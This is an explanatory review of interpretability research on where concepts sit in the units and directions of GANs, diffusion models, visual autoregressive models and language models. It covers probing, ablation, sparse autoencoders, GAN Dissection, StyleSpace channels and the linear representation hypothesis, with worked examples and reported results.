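# Localisation of Concepts in the Units and Directions of Neural Generative Models

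## What does it mean for a concept to sit in one unit or along one direction?

Neural generative models are networks that learn from a large collection of images, text or other data to produce more of the same kind. Between input and output, they work with vectors, which are long lists of numbers that nobody labelled in advance. Some of these numbers still correspond to concepts that people recognise. One number may rise whenever a picture contains a tree, and a fixed combination of several may follow the sentiment of a text. A concept is localised when it is concentrated in one or a few of these numbers (units) or along one such combination (a direction). Other concepts are spread across the vector. Geoffrey Hinton and others were already describing how a network can spread a concept over many units in 1986, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026),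 a review of research on network internals.

Four families of model supply most of the evidence. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns a vector of random numbers into an image, and a second network, which learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. The generator is trained to make images that the second network classifies as real. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short noisy vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that vector. It is trained to reduce the error in the rebuilt image while keeping the vectors close to a standard normal distribution. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted images, and makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. A language model predicts the next word or piece of a word from the text before it. Most current language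 models are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to one running vector, the residual stream.

All four compute in layers. For a given input, a layer outputs *d* numbers, its activations, which form a vector *h*. A unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of this vector. Many image networks use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of the picture. In these layers, the whole map of one filter's responses, called a channel, counts as one unit. A direction is a fixed vector *v* in the same space as *h*. Multiplying *v* and *h* coordinate by coordinate and adding the products gives a single number, the projection of *h* on *v*. Every unit is also a direction, with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 everywhere else, but almost all directions combine several units.

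Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable piece of information that stays recognisable across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. Theorists often make the stronger assumption that there is a list of true factors, which are variables that vary in the data and shape it. For pictures of faces, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, name head angle, skin brightness and hair length. A representation is axis-aligned when each factor's direction coincides with a coordinate axis, so that each factor has its own unit. A monosemantic unit responds to one concept, while a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones, such as the neuron in Bereska and Gavves (2024), *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, that both cats and cars activate.

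### What a rotation does

Take a layer with two units, and two independent factors with equal spread: *a*, the angle of a head, and *b*, the brightness of the skin. Suppose at first that the network stores one factor in each unit. Now rotate the space by 45 degrees. The two units become

*u*₁ = (*a* − *b*)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*a* + *b*)/√2.

The rotation loses no information. A linear readout, a weighted sum of the units, still recovers both factors exactly: *a* = (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2 and *b* = (*u*₂ − *u*₁)/√2. But the individual units are now hard to interpret. The second unit equals 1.41 for a head with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, for one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, and for one with both at 1. Each unit's correlation with each factor is 0.71 in absolute value. The factors still have their own directions, at right angles to each other, but neither direction lines up with a single unit.

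The difference matters when someone intervenes. Setting *u*₂ to zero damages both factors, because the readout for *a* becomes (*a* − *b*)/2 and the readout for *b* becomes (*b* − *a*)/2. Subtracting the activation's projection onto the direction of *a* removes *a* and leaves *b* unchanged.

Rolínek and colleagues give a three-factor version in which the first coordinate becomes 0.75 times the head angle plus 0.25 times the skin brightness plus 0.61 times the hair length. A decoder that first undoes the rotation rebuilds every picture as well as before. Accurate reconstruction alone therefore does not favour one concept per unit, and where researchers do find axis alignment, something else must account for it. Nor is a polysemantic unit proof of superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions, because Bereska and Gavves list rotated but orthogonal directions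 as another possible cause.

If concepts can lie along any direction, researchers need a way to find the right ones. This is fairly easy with labelled examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, train a linear classifier to separate the activations for images that show a concept, such as stripes, from those for random images. They take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept's direction. Without labels, researchers commonly use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation *h* as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training minimises the squared error of the rewritten activation plus a penalty on the sizes of the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. The dictionary usually holds several times as many directions as the layer has units.

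### Readable, selective, causal

To say that a concept "sits" in a unit or along a direction can mean that the concept can be read from that unit or direction, that the unit or direction responds only to that concept, or that intervening on it changes what the model produces. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

The simplest test of readability is a linear probe, a classifier or regression that predicts the concept from the activations. It can mislead because networks carry information that they do not need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance from networks whose task did not require it, even when the property was scattered through the training data as random noise. Networks with less capacity carried less of this unneeded information but did their own task just as well. A good score may also reflect the probe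 rather than the network, since a flexible enough classifier can fit almost anything. One check, which Barez and colleagues describe and credit to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. Kim and colleagues address a related problem, that random images also yield a direction. They repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep a concept only if its measured influence on the output is consistent. A good probe score directly shows only how easily information can be extracted from a representation, but according to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers have also taken it to show other things, such as the representation's quality.

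For selectivity there are several scores. The one in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) takes a unit's mean activity for the class that excites it most, μ_max, and its mean activity over all other classes, μ_rest, and computes

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest).

A unit that is equally active for every class gets 0, and one that is active for a single class gets 1. Because the score averages activity over all the other classes, a polysemantic unit can still score high. For example, if a unit has activity 4 for cats, 4 for cars and 0 for eight other classes, its mean over the nine classes other than cats is 0.44, which gives it a selectivity of 0.8. The index also underrates units that carry a little information about every class, so the same paper repeated its analyses with mutual information, a measure of how far one variable reduces uncertainty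 about another. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) also bases its selectivity score on information theory. "Grandmother cell" is neuroscientists' name for a cell that responds to a single concept.

Testing whether a unit or direction has a causal role requires an intervention. Ablation sets the unit or direction to zero or to a neutral value; insertion raises it where it was low. In the GAN Dissection experiments, for instance, switching off units in an image generator made trees disappear from the pictures. But if other units carry the same information, removing one changes nothing, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the unit had no role. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this problem of redundancy for the whole literature on removing single units. The choice of measure can also hide an effect. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*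 (2018), a study of image classifiers, removing one selective unit had little effect on overall accuracy but could still cause a large drop in accuracy for a single class.

An intervention that produces a behaviour shows one sufficient way to produce it, but the network may ordinarily use another, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A direction that reliably makes a model more polite may also mix politeness with other concepts.

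There is now good evidence that one of these claims can be true of a unit or direction when another is false. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studies a physics network rather than an image or text generator, but it provides an unusually clear example. The network's sparse-autoencoder directions had a validated meaning, yet neither removing them nor writing them in changed its estimate of where a particle was heading. Strong activity is also an unreliable guide to causal effect. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) silenced units in 17 language models, chosen by their estimated effect on the model's error. The damage was specific to Chinese in all 17 models, but the effect for English was indistinguishable from zero in 12 of them. When the units were ranked a different way, the asymmetry reversed.

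Researchers sometimes claim more than they have tested. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This was a pilot study that depended on a contestable reading of verbs such as "encodes", so the share is only a rough estimate.

### Scoring the match between units and factors

When the true factors are known, as in artificial data, researchers can ask how well a whole set of units matches them. The standard score is the mean correlation coefficient, which, according to *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) sets out the procedure. Compute the correlation between every true factor and every unit, pair the factors with the units one to one so that the average correlation is as high as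 possible, ignoring signs, and report that average. With factors *z*₁ to *z_d*, units *u*₁ to *u_d* and π running over the possible pairings,

MCC = max over π of (1/*d*) Σ |corr(*z_j*, *u*_π(*j*))|.

Swapping two units leaves the score unchanged, and so does multiplying one of them by −3. The score therefore measures recovery up to reordering and scaling, which is the strongest guarantee that identifiability theorems usually offer. A model is identifiable if every best solution recovers the true factors, up to some stated ambiguity. In the two-factor example, the original layer scores 1 and the rotated layer 0.71. Linear readout is usually measured by *R*², the share of variance in the factors that a weighted sum of units explains. *R*² is 1 for both layers, so it does not distinguish them. A score of 0.71 is the lowest that any rotation of two independent factors can produce, so it does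 not mean that the units are "71 per cent aligned".

The mean correlation coefficient can mislead in other ways, which Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested in *Who Guards the Guardians?* using artificial encoders whose quality they knew in advance. When the factors are correlated, most mixtures of them correlate with each factor nearly as well as a clean copy would, so the score approaches 1 even though every unit is mixed. Pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many units as samples, because the matching step picks out chance correlations. This is a risk for language models, where a layer may have 4,096 coordinates and the experimenter a few hundred labelled sentences. An encoder that kept one factor out of ten and lost the rest still scored 1, because only matched pairs count. A factor that several units encode jointly, such as an angle stored as its sine and cosine, scores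 too low because no single unit matches it, even though the units together hold all of the information. A mean correlation coefficient means little without the score of a random encoder for comparison and some account of how the factors correlate.

### Which layer, and which place within it

Everything so far concerns one layer at a time. Finding the layer at which a concept matters is a separate, coarser task, and success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) demonstrates this in Chameleon-7B, a model of both images and text. A probe with access to all 4,096 coordinates reached its ceiling at every layer, while the causal effect centred on layer 5. A probe restricted to one chosen direction narrowed the range to roughly the first sixteen layers but did not single out layer 5. In a second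 model, BAGEL, only some layers allowed a good reading, and changing the single direction there had no effect.

The residual stream helps explain the first of these results. Each layer adds its output to the running vector, so an early layer's output can still be read from the vector at later layers unless one of them cancels it.

A concept's selective units also need not sit in one layer. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) picked the 1,000 most selective units in the language model Llama 3 for each of several personality traits. These units clustered in two bands, around layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19, but where they first appeared varied by trait. Units for agreeableness were already plentiful in the earliest layers, whereas units for negative emotionality became common only from the middle of the network onwards.

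## What have researchers found in the units and directions of image generators?

Image generators are convenient for testing localisation because researchers can compare where a unit is active with where an object appears in the picture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made this comparison for Progressive GANs trained on photographs of scenes such as churches, kitchens and living rooms. Each layer's activations contain everything that the later layers use to draw the picture, so they must also contain information about every visible object. Bau and colleagues asked what form this information takes, and in particular whether a small set of units mainly determines whether an object such as a tree or a door appears.

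### Object units in GANs

Each unit in these convolutional generators is a coarse map with one activation for each region of the picture. Bau and colleagues enlarged the map to the size of the picture and marked every pixel where it exceeded a threshold. A separate segmentation network labelled the pixels of the same picture with 336 kinds of object, as well as object parts and materials. The overlap score for unit *u* and class *c* is the intersection of the two regions divided by their union:

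IoU(*u*, *c*) = E|*M_u* ∩ *S_c*| / E|*M_u* ∪ *S_c*|.

*M_u* is the set of pixels that the unit marks, *S_c* is the set labelled *c*, and E is the average over generated pictures. Bau and colleagues chose a threshold for each pair of unit and class, using separate pictures, to make the marked region as informative as possible about the class.

A score of 1 means the unit marks the object exactly, but real scores are much lower. One unit in the third layer of a dining-room generator matched tables with a score of 0.34, and one in the fourth layer of a living-room generator matched sofas with 0.29. If the two regions were equally large, a score of 0.34 would mean that about half of each lay inside the other. The table unit is still remarkable because the tables it marked differed in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter. It was one of 31 units, out of 512 in its layer, that matched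 tables or parts of tables. In the living-room layer, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas. Bau and colleagues also used a lenient standard when they compared generators, counting a unit as matching a class if its overlap exceeded 0.05 and its pixel accuracy exceeded 0.75.

To check the labels, they showed online workers the patches that most strongly activated each unit in one layer of the living-room generator and asked for a description in one or two words. For 201 of the 512 units, at least half of the descriptions agreed. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of the 201, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels. In one of the failures, people called a unit "sofa" after seeing the 20 pictures that activated it most, but across 1,000 pictures it responded to ceilings more often than sofas. The automatic method also could not label a unit that responded to the white bars of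 letterboxed pictures, because the segmentation network had no category for them.

Units at different depths matched different kinds of concepts. In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, almost no first-layer units matched objects, though two tended to match the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. No single first-layer unit corresponds to a sofa, although the first layer must already determine whether the picture will contain one, since everything after it depends only on its activations.

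Overlap is only a correlation, so Bau and colleagues also switched a set of units *U* off, to zero, and on, to the average values that its units have where the object is present. The average causal effect on class *c* is

ACE(*U* → *c*) = E[*s_c*(*x*_on)] − E[*s_c*(*x*_off)],

where *s_c* records whether the object appears at the chosen place, scaled by how common the object normally is. This difference adds together how much of the object insertion creates and how much ablation removes. A set can therefore score well even if other units make up for its loss, provided that switching it on produces the object.

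Bau and colleagues found that objects "tend to depend on more than one unit", so they applied this measure to sets of units. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, far too many to try, so they gave every unit an adjustable strength between 0 and 1. They optimised all the strengths together for the largest causal effect, with a penalty to keep the set small, and kept the 20 units with the greatest strength. In a church generator, as they removed more of the tree units, more of the trees disappeared and the buildings remained.

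In a conference-room generator, switching off the appropriate set of 20 units removed most of the people, the curtains or the windows. Tables and chairs shrank or thinned out but rarely disappeared, and windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to treat the objects that define a scene as nearly mandatory. The experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation, that more than 20 units contribute to tables and chairs.

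Insertion experiments showed that later layers help determine whether door units produce a door and what it looks like. Bau and colleagues switched on the same 20 door units at single points in pictures of churches. On a building, this produced a door whose size, style and orientation suited the wall. In the sky or on a tree, it produced nothing. The change, made at layer 4, grew as it passed through the network and peaked at layer 12. It affected the final layers more near buildings than near trees or sky.

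The same approach can locate faults. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 units in layer 4 for which the pictures that activated them most contained visible flaws. Switching these units off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17.

The number of units that matched objects also depended on how the GAN was trained, and it rose during training. Giving the second network statistics about whole batches of pictures increased the variety of concepts with matching units by more than 40 per cent. These counts do not show whether units match objects better than arbitrary directions would. Testing that requires a comparison with rotated layers.

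### Style channels

StyleGAN2, a later GAN, has a different kind of unit. It turns the random input vector *z* into an intermediate vector *w* of 512 numbers. For each layer, an affine map (a set of weighted sums plus constants) then turns *w* into style parameters, one for each channel. A style parameter controls how strongly its channel varies by rescaling the layer's convolution weights. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) calls each of these parameters a style channel. Unlike the units in the Progressive GANs, a style channel has one value for the whole picture rather than a map of values. A generator of 1024 × 1024 pictures has 9,088 style channels, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 act on the conversion of those maps to colours.

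Wu and colleagues compared these channels with the coordinates of *z* and *w* in a model of faces. They generated 500,000 faces, scored them with classifiers for attributes such as grey hair and smiling, and trained regressors to predict 31 attributes from each set of coordinates. They compared the sets on three measures. Disentanglement is the degree to which each coordinate captures at most one attribute, completeness is the degree to which each attribute depends on at most one coordinate, and informativeness is how accurately all the coordinates together predict the attributes.

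| Coordinates | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| *w* | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style channels | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The last two rows resemble the rotation example with head angle and skin brightness. The style channels are affine functions of *w*, so they cannot contain information about faces that *w* lacks, and both representations predict attributes almost equally well. They differ in how well the attributes line up with single coordinates. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, in which one coordinate of *w* affects the style parameters of an entire layer, while one style channel affects a single feature map.

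Researchers used two methods to match channels to what they control. The first finds channels that affect a particular region of the picture. For each of 1,000 generated pictures, they computed how sensitive each part of the picture was to a small change in the channel, and compared the most sensitive area with segmented regions such as hair or mouth. They kept a channel if the same region matched best in most of the pictures, and at least twice as often as the next region. In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map channels (31 per cent) passed, compared with 15 per cent in a model of cars and 8 per cent in one of bedrooms. Most of these channels were in the middle layers. None of the 3,040 colour channels passed, and changing them altered colours across the picture without changing shapes.

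A channel can have a local effect without controlling anything people have a name for. Wu and colleagues inspected the ten most localised channels for each region of the face pictures. They judged that all ten eyebrow channels made a meaningful change, but only four of the neck channels and four of the ear channels did. They acknowledged that these judgements were subjective.

The second method starts from an attribute and a set of pictures that show it. For each picture, it measures how many standard deviations each channel lies from its average over all generated faces. If δ_*u* is this deviation for channel *u*, the channel's relevance is

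θ_*u* = |mean of δ_*u*| / standard deviation of δ_*u*,

with both quantities taken over the example pictures. The score is high when the examples all depart from the average in the same way. Wu and colleagues ranked the channels for 26 attributes, using 1,000 examples of each, and examined the top 30 by eye. Far fewer examples are usually enough. With 20 examples and a search limited to the relevant part of the face, the top five included a working channel more than 92 per cent of the time in tests on three attributes.

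Sixteen of the 26 attributes had at least one channel that controlled them on its own. Ten of these, including smiling, lipstick, gender and grey hair, had exactly one, while bangs had eight. According to Wu and colleagues, the eight were not redundant because each controlled a different hairstyle. Some channels controlled more than one attribute. Channel 479 of layer 12 controlled both black hair and blond hair, so it probably tracks how light the hair is. Three of the channels for bangs also controlled a receding hairline.

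No such channel was found for the other ten attributes, which include "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". These attributes tend to occur together with other visible features. Wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, for example, each had their own channels, so making a face younger requires changing several channels at once. Youth may therefore be represented by a direction rather than a unit. But failing to find a channel is only weak evidence that none exists, since the second method found none for arched or bushy eyebrows, although the first had already found one for each.

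Wu and colleagues also compared their single channels with directions from two earlier methods, GANSpace and InterFaceGAN. They used each method to change gender, grey hair and lipstick by the same amount, and measured how much other attributes changed. The single channels caused the least unintended change for all three. Three attributes are a small sample, and the classifiers that measured the side effects were imperfect. For example, the lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man, so Wu and colleagues relied on changes in its score rather than on its classifications.

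### One network, many steps

A GAN runs its generator once for each picture, so a layer and a unit number are enough to identify where a concept is located. A diffusion model runs the same network at every denoising step, and each unit takes a new value each time, so a concept might depend on a unit at the tenth step but not at the fortieth. Similarly, saying that a concept has a direction could mean that the direction works at one step, that it works at every step, or that a different direction works at each step.

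Early research concentrated on the bottleneck of the U-Net, the network inside many diffusion models. A U-Net shrinks the picture in stages to a small grid with many channels and then enlarges it. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) edited pictures by changing the activations at the bottleneck, which they named *h*-space, without retraining the model. They reported that the same change has a similar effect on different pictures and acts consistently across generation steps, that scaling the change scales the effect, and that the space tolerates disturbance. They demonstrated the method on several architectures and on pictures of faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms.

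*h*-space is large, even though it is built from the model's bottleneck. In the face model that *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) describes, the bottleneck has 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 32,768 numbers. A point in *h*-space consists of all these numbers at all *T* steps. A direction is therefore a sequence of offsets, one for each step, that the researcher adds while the model generates the picture. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, the starting noise and the offsets determine the result. If changes act consistently across steps, the same offset can be used at every step.

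Other researchers searched for directions without naming an attribute first. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in the noisy picture *x_t* that strongly affect the bottleneck. A very small step *v* in the noisy picture changes the bottleneck by *Jv*, where *J* is the matrix of partial derivatives of the bottleneck with respect to the picture. The method selects the steps of length 1 that make *Jv* longest, because they change the bottleneck most. Each direction found this way belongs to one picture at one step. To obtain directions that apply to every picture, the method in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) relies on the bottleneck responding similarly across pictures. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023)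 describes this procedure as averaging the directions of individual pictures. Such an average can be useful for editing even if it is not the best direction for any one picture.

Recent work has mostly turned to sparse autoencoders, and the methods differ in how they handle the denoising steps. *CASL* (2026) still uses the bottleneck and trains on activations from a fixed step. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for every step and related the features afterwards, that Surkov and colleagues reused a dictionary trained at one step, and that Huang and colleagues gave a shared dictionary the step as an extra input. Its own method learns one code for the entire run, so each feature has a time course instead of a separate value to interpret at every step.

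The choice matters because the distribution of activations changes as denoising proceeds. *DifFRACT* (2026) studies a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of one part of a layer from that part's input. This part of the layer gets information about the current step only through its input. For the part of the model that handles text, transcoders without the step as an extra input had twice the error of those with it, or needed several times as many active features.

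Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended a single dictionary across network depth as well as time. From the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), they took one attention block in the shrinking half of the U-Net, one in the middle and two in the enlarging half. At each of 50 steps, they recorded the vector of 1,280 numbers that each block added to its input at each position in the picture. Their autoencoder reconstructs each vector from at most 20 of the dictionary's 10,240 directions. Each block has its own small adapter before the encoder, and a step-dependent bias raises or lowers the features.

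This dictionary left 40 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 49 per cent for four separate dictionaries from earlier work. The figures are not fully comparable, because Lei and Yao ran the earlier dictionaries in their original setting of a single denoising step. A concept could also depend on something in the 40 per cent that the dictionary does not capture.

To find the features for a concept in SDXL, Lei and Yao compared pairs of prompts that differed only in that concept and took the ten features in each block whose relative activation differed most. The features they found for a given concept changed during denoising. In the block from the shrinking half, the overlap between the current top five features and those at the first step fell from 0.746 to 0.485, and it also fell in the other three blocks. For trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, features in the shrinking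 half were active early and then faded, while others in the enlarging half became active later. The shrinking-half block still contributed most for the majority of concepts, but its share generally fell.

Part of this pattern may come from the autoencoder. Lei and Yao trained it with a penalty that pulls the average codes of different blocks towards those of the middle block, which is partly why the blocks share features. The bias for each step also acts directly on the features and could contribute to their rise and fall. The features also depend on the random seed. When Lei and Yao repeated the search with different seeds, the overlap between the two sets of ten averaged 0.525, or about seven features in common. For the earlier one-step dictionaries, the average was 0.737.

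Individual features did not always match the words in the prompts. Feature 6223 was among the top ten for cats, dogs and horses in the middle block, and its activity followed the animal's body. For other concepts, its average activity was ten to a hundred times lower. It seems to represent a four-legged body, for which the prompts had no separate word. Styles were harder to localise. "Cyberpunk" depends on neon colours, reflections and lighting across the whole scene, and suppressing 50 features in each block instead of ten weakened the style without fully removing it. Lei and Yao attribute the incomplete removal to their search for features, because suppression worked better on the prompts used in that search.

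Lei and Yao's interventions on objects and nudity were more successful. Of 139 pictures that a detector had classed as containing nudity, only one was still classed that way after suppression. For nudity, Lei and Yao subtracted about five times the top-ranked feature's contribution, and for other concepts ten times, with a cap on the total change at each step. Unlike an ordinary ablation, this pushes the activation well past zero, so the result is evidence of effective steering but doesn't show how much the model ordinarily depends on the direction. When a horse was removed, a person could take its place with roughly the same outline, because the early steps had already fixed the layout. Removing a green truck left the green colour in the picture.

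### Layer, scale and position

Visual autoregressive models also build a picture in stages, but by adding detail rather than removing noise. They first predict a very coarse version of the whole picture, then predict each finer scale from the coarser ones. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore identifies each place in the process by its network layer, its scale, and its position in the grid at that scale.

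Jiang and colleagues traced concepts through cross-attention, the part of a layer through which the prompt influences the picture. At each position, a layer gives every word a weight, multiplies the word's value vector by that weight, and adds up the results. They kept only the terms for the concept's words, such as "The Batman", and used the length of the summed vector as a score. The score is high where the position attends to those words and takes a large signal from them. The researchers averaged the score over many prompts for the same concept and used the averages to rank all the places.

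To test the ranking, the researchers replaced the text input at the top 5 per cent of places with the input from a neutral prompt, which has "a person" in place of "The Batman". The results below are averages over 500 prompts for the model Infinity. The scores measure how well the picture matches a description of the concept and of the background.

| Places changed | Match to concept | Match to background |
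|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-ranked 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-ranked 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

The random places are a more informative comparison than the lowest-ranked ones, because the lowest-ranked places hardly use the concept's words and changing those words there could not have had much effect. An exhaustive search over combinations of layer and scale lowered the match to the concept only slightly further, to 0.182.

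The first two of the model's ten scales, which are coarse, contained 94.7 per cent of the concept signal that the intervention intercepted. Every later scale builds on the earlier ones, so a change made in these two also has the most opportunity to spread. The top 5 per cent of places were stable as well. For four concepts, including Van Gogh's style and the Eiffel Tower, they overlapped by about 90 per cent between random seeds and about 84 per cent between prompts, but only about 4 per cent between different concepts. Jiang and colleagues chose the 5 per cent cut-off by trial and expect closely related concepts to share more of their places.

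This experiment locates a concept in a narrower sense than the work on the table unit or the style channels did. The three coordinates identify the points where text about Batman enters the picture. Each point has a vector of activations, and the method does not determine whether Batman is represented by one unit of that vector, one direction, or many.

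## Why would training turn a concept into a straight direction?

Several of the image-editing methods add the same vector to the activations for different pictures. The design of a neural network doesn't guarantee that this will work. A generator computes a nonlinear function, so the change that makes one face smile could have pointed in an unrelated direction for the next face. The most developed explanations of why concepts often have a fixed direction are about language models, because the last step of a language model is a simple formula.

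### From probabilities to directions

A language model turns the text so far, the context *x*, into a final vector λ(*x*) with *d* coordinates. It also stores a vector γ(*y*) of the same length for every word *y* in its vocabulary. The projection of λ(*x*) on γ(*y*), written λ(*x*)·γ(*y*), is the word's score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

P(*y* | *x*) = exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*)) / Σ_*y*′ exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*′)).

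The denominator is the same for every word, so it cancels in a comparison of two words. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, called the log-odds, is

log [P(queen | *x*) / P(king | *x*)] = λ(*x*)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The log-odds are therefore a linear function of the context vector. This is true of any two words, however unrelated, even before training starts, so it does not show that gender has a direction. Gender has a direction only if the direction from "king" to "queen" matches the one from "man" to "woman", and if changing "he" to "she" in a context always moves the context vector the same way.

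Suppose that changing "he" to "she" always raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 6, whatever else the context contains. A rise from −3 to 3, for example, takes the probability of "queen" from about 5 to 95 per cent when these are the only two options. If *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the two versions of the context, and δ = γ(queen) − γ(king), then

(λ(*x*₁) − λ(*x*₀))·δ = 6.

Let the vectors have two coordinates and let δ = (2, 0). The change in the context vector must then have 3 as its first coordinate, but its second coordinate can be anything. The change could be (3, 0) in one context and (3, 5) in another, which point in different directions. A second word pair can fix the second coordinate. Suppose that γ(King) − γ(king) = (0, 1), and that changing the pronoun has no effect on capital letters. The second coordinate must then be 0, so the change is (3, 0) in every context. In general, if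 the change has a constant effect on the log-odds of each of *d* word pairs, and the *d* differences between word vectors are linearly independent, then the change is the same vector in every context.

This condition holds only roughly in real text. For example, if a context has already named Elizabeth II, one more "she" should hardly change the odds. If all the effects shrink in the same proportion, the change gets shorter but keeps its direction.

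### Reading and steering

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalised this idea in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Researchers had used the name "linear representation hypothesis" for at least three claims: that differences such as "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" lie along one line, that a linear probe can measure a concept, and that adding a vector can change one concept without changing others. Park and colleagues worked out how these claims are related.

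"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as a factor with two values that depends on the context and influences the next word. A concept's counterfactual pairs are pairs of words that differ only in that factor. The paper assumes that a word always reveals the value, so "king" is always male. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Gender and language (English or French) are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist.

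A concept *W* has a linear representation among the word vectors if the difference within every counterfactual pair is a positive multiple of one vector, γ_*W*. The softmax links this to reading, because it makes the log-odds for every pair equal to αλ(*x*)·γ_*W*, where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. A trained probe might find a different direction, because it can use correlations. If French texts were more often about men, a probe for French could rely partly on signs of maleness, which the vector from word pairs would not include.

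Steering means adding a vector to the context vector. Park and colleagues consider pairs of contexts that differ in the probability they give to *W* but not in anything separable from it, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". If the differences between such contexts are all positive multiples of one vector, λ_*W*, that vector satisfies

λ_*W*·γ_*W* > 0 and λ_*W*·γ_*Z* = 0

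for every separable concept *Z*. Adding the gender vector therefore raises the odds of "queen" against "king" and leaves the odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged.

The best direction for reading a concept may differ from the best one for steering it. For example, if γ_*W* = (1, 0) and γ_*Z* = (1, 1), adding the reading direction (1, 0) to a context vector λ raises both λ·γ_*W* and λ·γ_*Z* by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises λ·γ_*W* by 1 without changing λ·γ_*Z*. Steering with a probe's weights can therefore disturb other concepts even if the theory holds exactly.

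Training does not determine the angle between two such directions. If *A* is any invertible matrix, replacing every γ with *A*γ and every λ with (*A*⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves all the scores unchanged, so the model's predictions and training loss stay the same. Rotations preserve angles, but some choices of *A* stretch the space and turn right angles into acute ones. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) relies on this freedom to choose *A*.

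Park and colleagues therefore looked for an inner product, a rule for computing lengths and angles, that puts separable concepts at right angles. They assumed that if someone draws a word uniformly from the vocabulary, its value for one concept carries no information about its value for a separable one. This still leaves *d* numbers free. They had no principle for choosing them and took the simplest option, which gives

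⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The same matrix converts a reading direction into a steering direction, λ_*W* = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_*W*. This is convenient, because word pairs are much easier to collect than sentences that differ in exactly one concept.

They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts. Most were relations from a standard set of analogies, such as singular and plural or country and capital, and four were pairs of languages. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the words in all pairs but one, then checked whether the difference in the remaining pair pointed the same way. For 26 of the concepts, the pairs aligned with the average much better than random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, perhaps because a car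 and its engine differ in many other respects.

The direction derived from French and Spanish words also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. In the context "Long live the", adding a large enough multiple of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. In the same kind of experiment, the odds of "King" relative to "king" did not change.

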